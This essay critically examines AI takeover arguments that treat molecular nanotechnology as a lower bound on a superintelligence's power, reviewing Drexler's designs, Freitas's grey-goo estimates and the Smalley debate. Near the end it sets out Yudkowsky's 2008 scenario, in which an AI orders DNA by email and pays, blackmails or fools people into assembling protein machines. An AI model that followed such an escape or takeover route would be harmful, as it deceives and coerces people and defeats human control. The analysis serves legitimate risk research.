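# Using a Technology's Feasibility as a Lower Bound on What an AI Could Do in Takeover Arguments

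## How the argument works

A takeover argument is meant to show that a sufficiently capable artificial intelligence could gain control of the world and that people could not win it back. Anyone making the argument has to explain how an AI could get that power when it starts as software on other people's computers, and other people own the power stations, factories and armies. Some writers rely on a technology that nobody has built, usually molecular nanotechnology, which would use molecule-sized machines to build products, including copies of themselves, with atomic precision. They treat the technology as a lower bound on the AI's power, without insisting that the AI would use it. On their reasoning, the AI would be at least as powerful as the technology would make it, so the conclusion should hold whichever route the AI takes.

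Takeover means that an AI, or a group of AIs, gains control over the world and people cannot reverse it. Related definitions are looser. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the term both for people passively ceding control and for AIs actively undermining the measures meant to control them. Arguments from an unbuilt technology concern the active kind, since an AI would not need to overpower people who had already handed it everything. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarises work by the philosopher Adam Bales, who distinguishes domination, in which AIs exercise power over people, from disenfranchisement, in which AIs merely play the key role in settling humanity's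 future. The starkest definition is from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, who uses "defeat" to mean that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025).

Superintelligence means an AI much better than the best humans at practically all intellectual work, including science and engineering. Some takeover arguments assume a less capable AI. The argument in Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) requires only what he calls advanced capability, meaning that the AI outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that grant significant power in today's world. An AI could meet that condition and still be mediocre at chemistry, so it may be unable to build a technology that a superintelligence could build.

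### Predicting the result without the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the best-known author of such arguments, explained in his essay *Belief in Intelligence* how someone can predict an outcome without predicting the steps. A weak chess player cannot guess Garry Kasparov's next move, but can predict that Kasparov will beat an ordinary grandmaster. Likewise, a visitor whose friend is driving them to the airport through an unfamiliar city is confident of arriving, even though they cannot tell which way the car will turn at any junction. According to Yudkowsky, the visitor is confident because the friend wants them to catch the flight, plans well enough to manage it, and knows the city.

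Expecting a skilled agent to succeed also assumes that success is possible. A driver can reach the airport only if a road goes there, and even Kasparov cannot win from a lost position. In chess and driving, long experience shows that a skilled person can succeed. No AI has ever taken over the world, so a sceptic may reasonably doubt that any amount of intelligence could get a program from a data centre to control of the planet. Naming a technology responds to that doubt by describing one way it could happen.

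### The premises and the mathematics

Suppose a hiker has three hours of daylight left to cross a river, and there is a bridge an hour's walk upstream. Because of the bridge, we know she can cross before dark, even if she ends up using a ford or persuading a farmer to row her over. We know this only because she can reach the bridge in time and use it. We couldn't conclude the same from a bridge two days' walk away, or from a nearby one where a guard would turn her back.

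The takeover argument has the same shape, with a technology T in place of the bridge:

1. Technology T can be built.
2. Having T would be enough for takeover.
3. A sufficiently capable AI could reach T, or something at least as powerful.
4. So a sufficiently capable AI could take over, whichever route it chose.

Published versions of the argument are rarely this tidy. For instance, in his 2022 list of dangers, written for MIRI, Yudkowsky makes the general claim that a powerful enough mind could easily acquire overwhelming capabilities, and offers a nanotechnology story as his "lower-bound model" of how it could do so.

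Premise 2 requires more than a weapon, because an AI that killed or disarmed everyone and then lost its electricity would have gained nothing. T must therefore also make the AI self-sufficient, meaning able to keep its power, chips and factories running without people, unless it already is.

The step from the premises to the conclusion takes one line of mathematics. Let R be the set of options that the AI can reach, and for each option x let V(x) be the power that x would give it. The best option in a set is at least as good as any particular member, so:

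max V(x) over all x in R ≥ V(T), for every T in R.

If takeover requires some level of power τ, and V(T) ≥ τ, then the AI's best option also reaches τ. The argument doesn't require anyone to know, or even imagine, what that option is. Adding unknown options to R can raise the maximum but never lower it, so people who make this argument are not reassured by their own ignorance of what a superintelligence would think of.

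One can dispute the two conditions, that T is in R and that V(T) ≥ τ, but not the inequality itself. Treating power as a single number also hides the fact that the power an option gives depends on how others respond. A technology that would overwhelm an unprepared world might fail against governments with capable AIs of their own, so V(T) has to be the power that remains after people have resisted.

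The bound also applies to the AI's best option, but an AI takes the option it believes is best, and a poor planner can overlook one that would succeed. The phrase "whichever route it chose" therefore refers to the routes a competent AI would choose, not to every possible route. Yudkowsky's airport example likewise assumes a competent driver.

### Possible, buildable, reachable

Whether T belongs to R depends on what "feasible" means, and people use the word in at least three senses. A technology is physically possible if the laws of nature permit it, even if no one could build it. It is buildable if some sequence of real steps would produce it, given enough time and resources. It is reachable if a particular AI could build it from its actual starting position, in the time available and despite any resistance.

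In 1600, an aeroplane was physically possible but not reachable. The laws of nature permitted powered flight, and engineers later built aeroplanes, so they were buildable too. But no one in 1600 could have built one with the engines, materials and knowledge of the day. A commenter in the forum thread *What if he just said "Some sort of super-powerful nanofactory-like thing?"* argued against sceptics that cars and flying machines were "impossible" only relative to the research capacity of 1600, which later grew enormously. This is a fair reply to someone who calls a technology impossible. The example also shows that the gap between possible and reachable can be large, in this case about three centuries. A superintelligence might close such a gap much faster than people did, but showing that a technology is possible doesn't establish how much faster.

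The three senses nest. Write P for the set of physically possible technologies and B for the buildable ones. Everything reachable is buildable and everything buildable is possible, so:

max V over R ≤ max V over B ≤ max V over P.

A calculation showing that T is physically possible places T in P, the set of things physics permits. This gives a lower bound on P, the largest of the three quantities. The takeover argument is about the smallest, what a particular AI could do, and the calculation gives no lower bound on that. What physics permits is only an upper bound on what that AI could do.

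The phrase "lower bound" makes this easy to miss, because writers use it for both P and R. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes living things as setting a lower bound on what is possible, which is a claim about P. Its prediction that a superintelligence would end up with technology at least as powerful as nanotechnology is a claim about R. The supplement distinguishes the two with some care. It notes that a one-kilogram sphere of flawless diamond is easy to describe on paper and much harder to synthesise, and it concedes that early smarter-than-human AIs might be unable to build what physics allows. Its best guess, which is premise 3, is that a superintelligence could do so, because such engineering seems to be mostly a matter of thinking and the experiments need not take very long. Calculations of how the finished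 machine would perform are not evidence for or against either of those reasons.

Epoch AI's essay *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) describes the same gap. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, argues that people have thought hard about how good AIs might become but very little about how hard particular technologies are to develop. It proposes defining one technology concretely, stating some assumptions about the AIs, such as how many there are, how fast they run and what machinery they control, and then estimating how much time or what resources those AIs would need. Exploratory engineering, the analysis of machines that nobody can yet make, usually leaves out the assumptions about AI. At its best, it describes a plausible pathway, which is evidence that a technology can be built, but this doesn't settle whether a particular builder could develop it from a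 given starting point by a given deadline.

The same essay uses a shortcut that avoids having to model a superintelligence. Other things being equal, R grows with ability, because a stronger AI could build whatever a weaker one could. Epoch AI imagines a billion AIs, each at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. If those AIs could develop molecular nanotechnology within a few years, a billion much smarter ones could too. Showing that the expert-level AIs would fail wouldn't rule out success by the smarter ones, but it would narrow the debate to what the extra intelligence would have to supply.

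### Forecasts, probabilities and motives

A lower bound says that an AI could do at least as much as T would allow, without predicting that it will use T. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* allows that a superintelligence's first move might not involve nanotechnology, and claims only that the result would be "at least that decisive" if the AI could build it. Readers easily miss this distinction. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a critique by the blogger titotal, introduces Yudkowsky's scenario as what the AI will do just before calling it a lower bound.

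A popular objection, made in a comment in the forum discussion *For FAI*, is that nanotechnology is a burdensome detail. Advanced AI together with nanotechnology is less probable than advanced AI alone, so adding nanotechnology should make the story harder to believe. This is correct if the story is a forecast, because takeover by means of nanotechnology cannot be more probable than takeover. The lower-bound argument instead uses nanotechnology as one possible means of takeover. If there is a probability q that a given AI could reach T and that T would be enough, then the probability that the AI is able to take over is at least q. Further candidate technologies can raise that lower bound but not reduce it. For example, two candidates at an invented 20% each would put it somewhere between 20% and 40%, depending on how much the two possibilities overlap. The objection still has some force,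 because an argument with only one candidate can establish a lower bound no higher than q, however vividly it describes the technology.

q is also not the probability of takeover, since an AI may be able to do something and never do it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three factors that would all have to be present for loss of control: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the AI access and opportunity. The lower-bound argument addresses capabilities and, in part, the environment, because what an AI can reach depends on where it starts. For example, an AI with access to cloud computing has opportunities that a customer-service chatbot lacks.

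The lower-bound argument concerns only whether an AI's attempt at takeover would succeed, not whether the AI would make one. Some other accounts of takeover include the motive. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), for example, describes AIs whose goals conflict with human interests and who may choose to disempower the people trying to control them. Karnofsky leaves the motive open, saying that AI could defeat humanity "if (for whatever reason) it were pointed toward that goal". Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence would probably want control, but he argues for this separately, from the claims that high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal (orthogonality) and that most goals give an AI reason to acquire power and resources (instrumental convergence). Someone could accept every premise about T and still expect no takeover because they expect developers to succeed in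 giving AIs harmless goals.

*An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, by a member of MIRI's staff, separates the claim about AIs' capability from two premises about their motives and values. The capability premise is that some early developers will be able to build systems that could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that nobody could stop them, "if they want one". The essay also lists ways this premise could be false. There might be no way to turn intelligence into control of the world, in which case greater intelligence never adds an option with V(x) ≥ τ to R. Or such options might exist, but the early AIs might not be smart enough to use any of them. Showing that T is physically possible doesn't resolve either doubt unless there are also reasons to think that those early systems could build it.

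## Drexler's molecular machines: what can be calculated before anything is built

Molecular nanotechnology is the usual choice for T, and nearly all the evidence that it is feasible comes from calculation. The American engineer Eric Drexler described it for general readers in *Engines of Creation* (1986), then worked through the physics in *Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of his doctoral thesis at MIT. Nobody has been able to build his machines, so to argue about them he relied on what he called exploratory engineering.

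### Designing without building

Engineers usually design things to be built. Exploratory engineering also starts with a rough design on paper, but its purpose, according to LessWrong's *Exploratory Engineering*, is to understand what a future manufacturing process could produce.

The engineer first chooses a design that is easy to analyse, even if it is plainly not the best one. The computers in *Nanosystems*, for example, are mechanical. Rods slide past one another, and the position of one rod determines whether another can move. Yudkowsky and Soares explain in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* that rods were easier to analyse in 1992 than electronics. Drexler didn't think they were the best possible way to compute. Next, wherever the engineer is unsure of a fact, he assumes the answer that makes his task harder. Drexler assumed, for instance, that a single radiation strike would disable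 a machine. The engineer also leaves a margin, perhaps by loading each part to a small fraction of what it could bear. If the design still works on paper, he concludes that future technology could do at least this well, since later engineers could use this design or find a better one.

In symbols, let f(d, u) be the performance of design d, where u stands for the facts the engineer doesn't know, and let U be the range of values that u might take. Then:

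best possible performance ≥ f(d, u) ≥ min f(d, u′) over all u′ in U.

The second inequality holds only if the true u lies in U, and f has to account for everything that could stop the machine from working. A hundredfold margin on a wall's strength protects against a mistake about the wall, but not against a pump that jams.

Whether an assumption is cautious also depends on the claim being made. An engineer should assume weak steel when showing that a bridge will stand, but strong steel when showing that a demolition charge will bring it down.

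Even a sound bound of this kind does not establish when the technology will be built. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson quotes Drexler's description of the method as exploring "the timeless implications of known physical law" rather than the time-bound results of what people do.

### Three predictions, and the designs nobody built

Drexler's favourite precedent is spaceflight. In a passage reproduced in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler*, he writes that nobody in the early twentieth century had the metalworking skill to build a large rocket. But engineers understood rocket propulsion and could estimate the strength and weight of a large aluminium structure, so those who studied the matter were confident that multistage rockets could reach orbit.

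The central calculation came from Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, in 1903. If a rocket expels its exhaust at speed c, and its mass falls from m₀ to m₁ as it burns fuel, then (ignoring gravity and air resistance) it gains a speed of

Δv = c ln(m₀/m₁).

The faster a rocket's exhaust, the less fuel the rocket needs to reach a given speed. To reach twice its exhaust speed, a rocket must weigh about 7.4 times as much full as empty. To reach five times its exhaust speed, it must weigh about 148 times as much, which leaves almost no weight for the rocket itself. Epoch AI recounts that, 41 years before the first rocket reached space, Tsiolkovsky found that liquid fuels such as hydrogen and oxygen produce exhaust fast enough for space travel, while gunpowder does not.

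Epoch AI's other example is Arthur C. Clarke, the British science-fiction writer. He proposed relaying radio, television and telephone signals to nearly the whole world through three satellites above the equator, each staying over the same spot on the ground. Engineers put the first such satellite into orbit about 19 years later.

The physicist Richard Feynman made a third prediction in a 1959 lecture on miniaturisation, that all the books in the world could be stored in a cube one two-hundredth of an inch wide. He estimated that the books contained about 10¹⁵ bits and allowed 100 atoms for each bit. That makes 10¹⁷ atoms, or a cube about 460,000 atoms wide. With atoms roughly a quarter of a nanometre apart, the cube is about 0.12 millimetres across, which matches Feynman's figure. He knew that 100 atoms per bit was enough, because DNA uses only about 50.

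More than sixty years later, nobody sells such a cube. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it with a two-terabyte memory card, whose storage element measures 0.6 millimetres a side and holds one fifty-seventh of Feynman's library. They credit him with coming within three orders of magnitude. But the element takes up about a hundred times the volume of Feynman's cube, so it stores about 6,000 times fewer bits per cubic millimetre. Feynman seems to have been right about what physics allows, but his calculation gave little guidance about when engineers would achieve it. According to The New Atlantis' *The Nanotechnology Revolution*, he admitted that he had no clear idea how anyone would make or use tiny machines. He offered two $1,000 prizes to encourage people to start.

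These are good predictions, but people chose them after they had succeeded. Epoch AI concedes this about its own examples, and adds that the track record might look much worse if we could see all the failed attempts.

Examples of unbuilt designs are easy to find. *A Systems Design for a Prototype Space Colony*, a 1976 MIT study, was detailed enough to cover the radiation doses residents could tolerate and the pressure of the oxygen they would breathe, but no space colony has been built in the half century since. Epoch AI itself mentions a design for self-copying interstellar probes, published in the 1980s. Two later researchers used it to argue that humanity could colonise the reachable universe, but nobody has built the probes.

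It would be unfair to count these as refutations, because a study that finds a space colony possible doesn't predict that a government will pay for one, and no government has seriously tried. But this also makes the method hard to test, since building the machine would confirm the analysis, while defenders can explain any unbuilt machine by saying that nobody has built it yet. A real failure would be a design that looked sound on paper until well-funded engineers tried to build it and found it unworkable for a reason the analysis had missed. Without a list of such attempts, we can't work out a success rate from three successes. They do show that careful people have sometimes been right about machines decades before anyone could make them.

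### What *Nanosystems* proposes

Chemists normally mix substances and let the molecules collide until the right ones bond. Drexler instead proposed mechanosynthesis, in which a very small machine would hold a reactive molecule and move it to the exact place where it should bond. Repeating this many times would build a solid object with nearly every atom where the designer wanted it.

An obvious worry is heat, because everything at this scale shakes. Textbook physics gives the typical size of the shaking, σ, for a springy arm:

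σ = √(kT/s),

where T is the temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant and s is the arm's stiffness. At room temperature, a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre gives a σ of about 0.02 nanometres. Drexler wants to place molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres. That is five times the typical displacement, and along any one direction the arm would stray that far less than once in a million tries. An arm a hundred times softer would typically be off by 0.2 nanometres, which is more than the length of a carbon–carbon bond. This is one reason why Drexler's mature designs use stiff, diamond-like solids (diamondoid) and not protein.

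One can calculate whether the arm will bring the molecule to the right place. It is harder to establish that the molecule will then form the intended bond and detach from the tool. Critics have concentrated on this second question.

GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a review published in June 2015 for the Open Philanthropy Project, lists the book's performance figures. Each mechanosynthesis device would carry out more than a million operations per second, and a factory full of them would assemble a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds (less than three hours). The computers would perform 10¹⁶ instructions per second per watt. The materials would withstand more than 5 × 10¹⁰ pascals of tension, dozens of times what strong steel can bear.

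The factories could also make more factories, doubling the stock of equipment in under 10,000 seconds. Starting from one kilogram, thirty such doublings would produce about a million tonnes of machinery in three and a half days. That assumes that raw materials, energy and cooling never run short, which is very optimistic at that scale.

Drexler is associated with two machines that differ in how they are supplied. One is the nanofactory, perhaps small enough for a desktop. Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* lists its needs: a hydrocarbon such as natural gas or propane, small amounts of a few other simple molecules, electrical power and a means of cooling. The other is the free-roaming assembler of *Engines of Creation*, which would get its supplies from whatever it found. In an interview with Open Philanthropy (2015), Drexler agreed that *Engines* had used a less conservative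 standard of proof than *Nanosystems*. GiveWell also reports that he considers his analysis of roaming assemblers less certain than his analysis of nanofactories.

Takeover stories often involve replicators that roam freely. Yudkowsky and Soares, for instance, describe ones that need only sunlight and air. An AI that had only nanofactories would still be very dangerous, since it could mass-produce drones or equipment for enriching uranium, two of the uses that GiveWell found most worrying. But people could try to cut off its power and feedstock until it had built its own supply of both. The more careful of Drexler's two analyses is evidence for the feasibility of nanofactories, which depend more on their surroundings than roaming replicators do.

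Later work suggests that some of the book's estimates could be improved on. Four years after *Nanosystems*, Drexler and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle calculated that a different kind of computer from the book's would give off 10,000 times less heat per operation, though they made less cautious assumptions. Drexler had also sketched a manipulator arm that would have needed millions of atoms, and a later atom-by-atom design used only 2,596. Yudkowsky and Soares take this as a sign of how conservative the book was, and it is fair evidence about size and heat. But both improvements are themselves calculations, so they don't reduce doubt about whether the calculations leave something out.

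### An artificial red blood cell

In 1995 and 1996 Robert Freitas, a researcher on medical uses of nanotechnology, applied the method to an artificial red blood cell. His "respirocyte" would be a hollow sphere, one thousandth of a millimetre across, that carries oxygen under pressure.

Freitas (2002), in *Respirocytes*, judged that a wall of flawless diamond or sapphire could conservatively work at a stress of about 100,000 atmospheres. He then chose a peak operating pressure of 1,000 atmospheres, which leaves a safety factor of 100. He estimated that a natural red cell holds its oxygen at the equivalent of 0.51 atmospheres, of which it can deliver only 0.13 atmospheres to the body.

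Each device is a sphere of about 0.52 cubic microns that stores about 1.51 billion oxygen molecules at 1,000 atmospheres, or roughly 2.9 billion per cubic micron. A natural red cell has a volume of about 90 cubic microns and contains 270 million haemoglobin molecules, each of which can bind four oxygen molecules. It can therefore hold 1.08 billion oxygen molecules, or 12 million per cubic micron. The device stores about 240 times as much oxygen in the same space.

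Freitas's published figure is 236, and Yudkowsky and Soares repeat it as the extra oxygen delivered to tissue. But a natural red cell releases only about a quarter of the oxygen it carries, while Freitas assumes a respirocyte releases all of it. By his own inputs, the ratio for oxygen delivered should be nearer 950, so if 236 is a mistake, it understates the respirocyte's advantage.

Injecting about a litre of fluid, half of it respirocytes by volume, would put 954 trillion devices in the bloodstream. Together they would hold about 2.4 moles of oxygen. A resting adult uses roughly a hundredth of a mole a minute, so the supply would last nearly four hours, in line with Freitas's claim that a person could hold their breath for 3.8 hours.

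The strength calculation is simple and has a large margin. Other parts of the design are much more complicated, and Freitas explains why they are needed. Plain pressurised bubbles would empty too fast. Without help from natural red cells, a cubic centimetre of them would run out in two minutes. Adding them to the blood would also upset its balance of carbon dioxide and acid. So the respirocyte needs pumps to refill it at the lungs, a second tank for carbon dioxide, sensors, a computer and a power plant that runs on glucose. The pumps come from *Nanosystems*. Each is a rotor of about 100,000 atoms that would move a million molecules a second, and nobody had made one.

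Freitas addressed some of this with at least tenfold redundancy in every component. Redundancy helps if individual pumps fail at random, but not if the pump design cannot work. In *Nanomedicine, Volume I* he acknowledged other gaps. Researchers had trapped gas inside carbon nanotubes at around 1,300 atmospheres, so a leakproof wall looked achievable, but by 1998 nobody had computed how diamond and sapphire would behave where they met. A diamond vessel full of compressed oxygen might also burn or explode.

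Yudkowsky and Soares think it plausible that Freitas's exact design wouldn't work, and claim only that something could carry oxygen hundreds of times better than a red cell. Given the strength of diamond, that is a reasonable conclusion about what is possible. In 2002 Freitas thought people might be able to build such machines in 10 to 30 years, but 24 years later nobody has come close to building a respirocyte.

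### When caution points in both directions

Freitas also calculated how quickly self-copying machines could eat the living world, a scenario known as "grey goo". *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) calculates the maximum rate in order to find the least warning time people would have. A cautious estimate therefore gives the replicators every advantage that physics might allow.

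He began with copying alone. A population that grows exponentially from mass M₀ reaches mass M after a time

t = τ ln(M/M₀),

where τ is the time a machine needs to make its own mass. Freitas took a first replicator of 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms and a final mass of 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, limited by the carbon in living things. The logarithm is about 76. With τ at 100 seconds, the whole process would take 7,600 seconds, or a little over two hours.

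Waste heat makes this far too fast. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of replicator releases about 100 million joules (100 megajoules). The world's biomass is about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, so converting it would release some 5 × 10²³ joules. A planet with an average temperature of 27°C can radiate about 5 × 10¹⁶ watts more than it receives from the sun. Dividing one by the other gives 10⁷ seconds, which Freitas takes as the time for the last doubling. The earlier doublings that heat also slows bring the total to about seven months. If the replicators tried to hide by warming the Earth only 4°C, he estimated 20 months. (He didn't compute the two figures in the same way. According to his own table, 20 months is the length of the last doubling alone.)

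The weak point is the 100-megajoule figure, which Freitas took from Drexler. Drexler had given it for machines whose designers weren't trying to save energy. In *Nanosystems* it was a cautious choice, because it showed that the factories would work even if they wasted energy. But Freitas was looking for the fastest possible replicators, and wasting energy slows replicators down.

The programmer Hal Finney noticed this within weeks. In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, Finney (2000) pointed out that plants, by Freitas's own figures, use only 38 megajoules per kilogram of carbon to build themselves, so Freitas's paper assumed nanotechnology less capable than biology. At 10 megajoules per kilogram, the seven months become about three weeks. Drexler thought 0.1 might be possible in theory, which in Freitas's table shortens the process to less than six hours. Freitas had already objected that no known design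 was anywhere near that efficient, which is a sensible point in a forecast but not enough to establish a maximum.

The same thing happened in a separate calculation about airborne replicators, which would live on sunlight and gases in the air. Ultraviolet light would damage them, and Freitas followed Drexler in assuming that one broken chemical bond is fatal. His smallest long-lived replicator therefore needs a thick graphite shield. The working core has a radius of 59 nanometres and the whole machine 275, so the shield takes up about 99% of the volume, and nearly all the work of replication goes into copying it. Freitas still found that such machines could block out the sun in two days. If they could survive without the shield, his formulas would give about eleven hours.

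Other assumptions in the paper have the opposite effect, shortening the estimated time. Freitas's airborne replicators consist entirely of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, which he admits would be very difficult to achieve. Drexler's designs also need silicon and sulphur, and Freitas calculated that a shortage of sulphur alone could make some replicators on the ground up to 41 times slower. His two-day figure also leaves out the time the machines would take to spread around the world.

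Suppose the time needed grows with both the energy each copy wastes and the difficulty of finding materials. The minimum time comes from using the lowest value of each, and the maximum from using the highest. A calculation that uses the highest energy waste and the lowest difficulty gives a time between these two, so by itself it is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the time needed.

Yudkowsky and Soares concede as much about the radiation shield in a footnote. They call Freitas's result "a middling estimate" and suggest that the true limit might be three hours or thirty days, but almost surely not three years. They give no calculation to rule out three years. Their main text is less careful. It combines two separate calculations when it describes machines that darken the sky in under three days "while also consuming the entire biosphere". Freitas estimates that airborne machines would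 darken the sky in two days and need another 72 days to use up the carbon in the air. He separately estimates that consuming the biosphere would take months.

The useful bound for a takeover argument would be an upper limit on how long replicators would take, but the paper doesn't supply one. It also doesn't justify Freitas's conclusion that watchful authorities would have time to respond, because his defences are themselves advanced nanotechnology. One is a net of carbon fibres covering the whole Earth, carried by defensive robots launched from a million sites. Finney objected that Freitas had matched defenders able to inspect the cells of every plant and animal on the planet against attackers less efficient than grass. If only an AI had this technology, it would face no such defenders.

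### Smalley's fingers

Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist at Rice University. In a September 2001 *Scientific American* article, he raised what he called the "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" problems. He argued that a machine would need several fingers in a very small space to control a reaction atom by atom, and that they wouldn't fit because they are made of atoms themselves. Atoms would also tend to stick to the fingers, and so wouldn't go where the machine tried to put them. *Chemical & Engineering News* summarised both problems when it hosted a debate between Drexler and Smalley in December 2003.

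Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers. In an open letter published by the Foresight Institute, an organisation that promotes nanotechnology, he wrote that enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machinery of cells, do precise chemistry without fingers. His machines would likewise position whole reactive molecules, which would then bond through ordinary chemical reactions.

The example of living cells is a good reply to the claim that controlled assembly is impossible. According to The Kurzweil Library's *Drexler vs. Smalley on molecular assembly*, an account friendly to Drexler, Smalley had accepted by the 2003 exchange that something like an enzyme or a ribosome could do precise chemistry. But he now argued that such tools need water. This objection is more interesting because Drexler's mature machines are dry and hard. If controlled chemistry worked only in water, living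 cells would support the case for soft, wet machines but would be little evidence for diamond ones.

In a letter the following June, reprinted in Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler said he had found no scientist willing to endorse the claim about water. The claim does seem too strong, since chemists carry out many reactions without water. But the existence of dry chemistry falls far short of showing that a dry machine can carry out a million controlled reactions a second with hardly any errors. Smalley argued against only a few possible tools, though his conclusion required an argument against all of them. Drexler had calculations, but to prove his case he needed a tool that demonstrably worked.

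Neither side won over the other's supporters. In Foresight Institute's *Letters about Drexler/Smalley debate*, Merkle classified the eight letters that the magazine printed afterwards as five for molecular manufacturing, one against and two sceptical. He was Drexler's collaborator, and eight letters are a small sample. The New Atlantis (2004) claimed that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler since *Nanosystems*. None of the people GiveWell interviewed a decade later thought the exchange had settled whether the technology was feasible.

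### The 2006 review and the question of when

In 2006 a committee of the US National Academies considered Drexler's molecular machines at the request of Congress, giving them four pages in a wider review of the government's nanotechnology programme. GiveWell reports that the committee found no specific technical flaw in Drexler's calculations, but the committee declined to rely on them. It thought nobody could yet reliably predict the range of reactions such systems would achieve, their error rates, their speed or their efficiency. It recommended funding experiments that would connect the theory to something testable.

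Drexler, writing for the Oxford Martin School, called the assessment favourable. GiveWell called it inconclusive, which seems the better description. Whether a particular design works depends partly on its error rates and speed, so if those were uncertain, the lower bound was uncertain too. This holds even if, as a defender of exploratory engineering could say, the committee asked for too much because a lower bound requires only one working design, whatever the technology's eventual limits. Britain's Royal Society was more dismissive, saying it had "seen no evidence of the possibility of such nanoscale machines" in peer-reviewed work. GiveWell found that the Society had cited very little on the subject, and may have been criticising roaming assemblers more than factories.

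Hanson accepts far more of Drexler's case than these committees did, which makes his criticism more useful for judging takeover arguments. In Overcoming Bias he wrote that little in *Nanosystems* was likely to be very wrong, and that physics does allow a full nanotech industry. But he found that this told him little about how soon one would arrive. The calculations fit a world in which technology keeps growing at today's rate for a few more centuries, and equally one in which growth slows tenfold and continues for millennia. Hanson guessed that in the 27 years since *Engines* people had covered 10–30% of the distance, and that one to three centuries remained. (At a constant pace his percentages give about 60 to 240 years, so the lower end should be shorter.)

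Hanson also thought that Drexler had no argument for a sudden arrival beyond the fact that finished nanotechnology would work quickly. He observed that jet planes can circle the world in a day or two, yet the first country with any industry couldn't take over the world. It's easy to make the same mistake in takeover arguments. If a factory could double itself in three hours, we could calculate how fast production would grow once someone had the first factory, but not how long it would take to build that first one.

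One reader replied to Hanson that a century or two might be right for human researchers, but that sophisticated machine intelligence could reasonably be expected to speed things up. Hanson's guess extrapolates from human progress, so it isn't evidence that a superintelligence would need a century. But it does mean that anyone who expects the AI to need only months has to justify the difference with claims about the AI, and Epoch AI wants people to make that part of the analysis explicit.

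GiveWell's 2015 review, a self-described shallow overview, mostly reports what informed people believed. Those interviewed generally found some form of atomically precise manufacturing plausible in principle. Drexler and Chris Phoenix, another advocate, thought a dangerous version might take as little as a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on a route. The physicists Richard Jones and Philip Moriarty and the neurotechnologist Adam Marblestone expected it to take longer. They all thought a sudden leap was very unlikely to surprise anyone watching the field closely, unless someone ran a secret effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. An AI that wanted to take over would have strong reason to keep its project secret, though it might find one of that size hard to hide.

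The experts also disagreed about the route. Moriarty favoured starting with scanning probe microscopes, which researchers have used to move single atoms on a surface. Drexler, Jones and Marblestone saw more promise in soft materials such as DNA and protein, which fold and assemble themselves in water. Drexler expected that engineers could use soft machines to build harder ones, then use those to build the diamond machinery of *Nanosystems*. Jones doubted that anyone could use the soft machines to build the hard ones.

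## The 2008 scenario: from mail-order DNA to molecular machines

Jones doubts a step that Yudkowsky had described in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). In the chapter's scenario, a superintelligence uses soft protein machines to build harder and better ones, and has molecular nanotechnology in about a week. Drexler calculated how a finished machine would perform. Yudkowsky tries to explain how a program with an internet connection could build one, and premise 3 needs that explanation.

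### About a week

Yudkowsky begins with the speed of the brain, whose fastest nerve fibres carry signals at 150 metres per second, about half a millionth of the speed of light, and whose neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second. He concludes that physics would permit a brain that thinks a million times faster than a human one. Such a brain would do a year of human thinking in 31 seconds and a thousand years of it in under nine hours.

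The outside world would seem to it almost frozen. Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine a human civilisation locked in a box, able to act outside only through mechanical arms that move a few thousandths of a millimetre per second. Its members would put all their ingenuity into getting faster arms. He thinks molecular nanotechnology is the first thing that would occur to them, and gives "one imaginable fast pathway" to it:

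1. The AI learns to predict how proteins fold, well enough to design proteins that do particular jobs.
2. It emails the matching DNA sequences to laboratories that make such molecules to order.
3. It pays, blackmails or fools someone into receiving the vials and mixing them.
4. The proteins form a primitive machine that works in water and takes instructions from outside, perhaps as sound from a loudspeaker.
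5. That machine builds a better one, which builds a better one still, until the AI has molecular nanotechnology.

The week starts when the AI can first solve protein folding, so it excludes the time the AI needed to reach that point. Yudkowsky adds that some laboratories were already advertising a 72-hour turnaround.

He hedges the scenario heavily. He calls it "strictly something I am thinking of" and supposes that 19,500 years of thought (a week at a millionfold speed) would turn up something better. He raises the objection about burdensome details himself. One of the three "unreliable metaphors" he lists for superintelligence is an AI quickly inventing the technology of some future human civilisation, such as molecular nanotechnology. So it would be unfair to read the five steps as a forecast. But the chapter offers no other support for the figure of a week, so if the steps are only an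 illustration, that figure is too.

### Rapid infrastructure

The AI in this story would use nanotechnology to get what Yudkowsky calls rapid infrastructure, "means of manipulating the external world on a large scale in fast time". Existing factories have the scale but run at a human pace, and one very fast robot arm could not do enough by itself. Drexler's machines would have both speed and scale because they would work very fast and could multiply, using atoms as a plentiful supply of identical, precise parts.

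Yudkowsky argues that once an AI had rapid infrastructure, events would happen on its timescale. It wouldn't need robot armies or blackmail, and people would have lost before they finished deciding to act. This argument for premise 2 applies to any technology that is fast enough and can grow large enough, and he says several times in the chapter that something other than nanotechnology might work.

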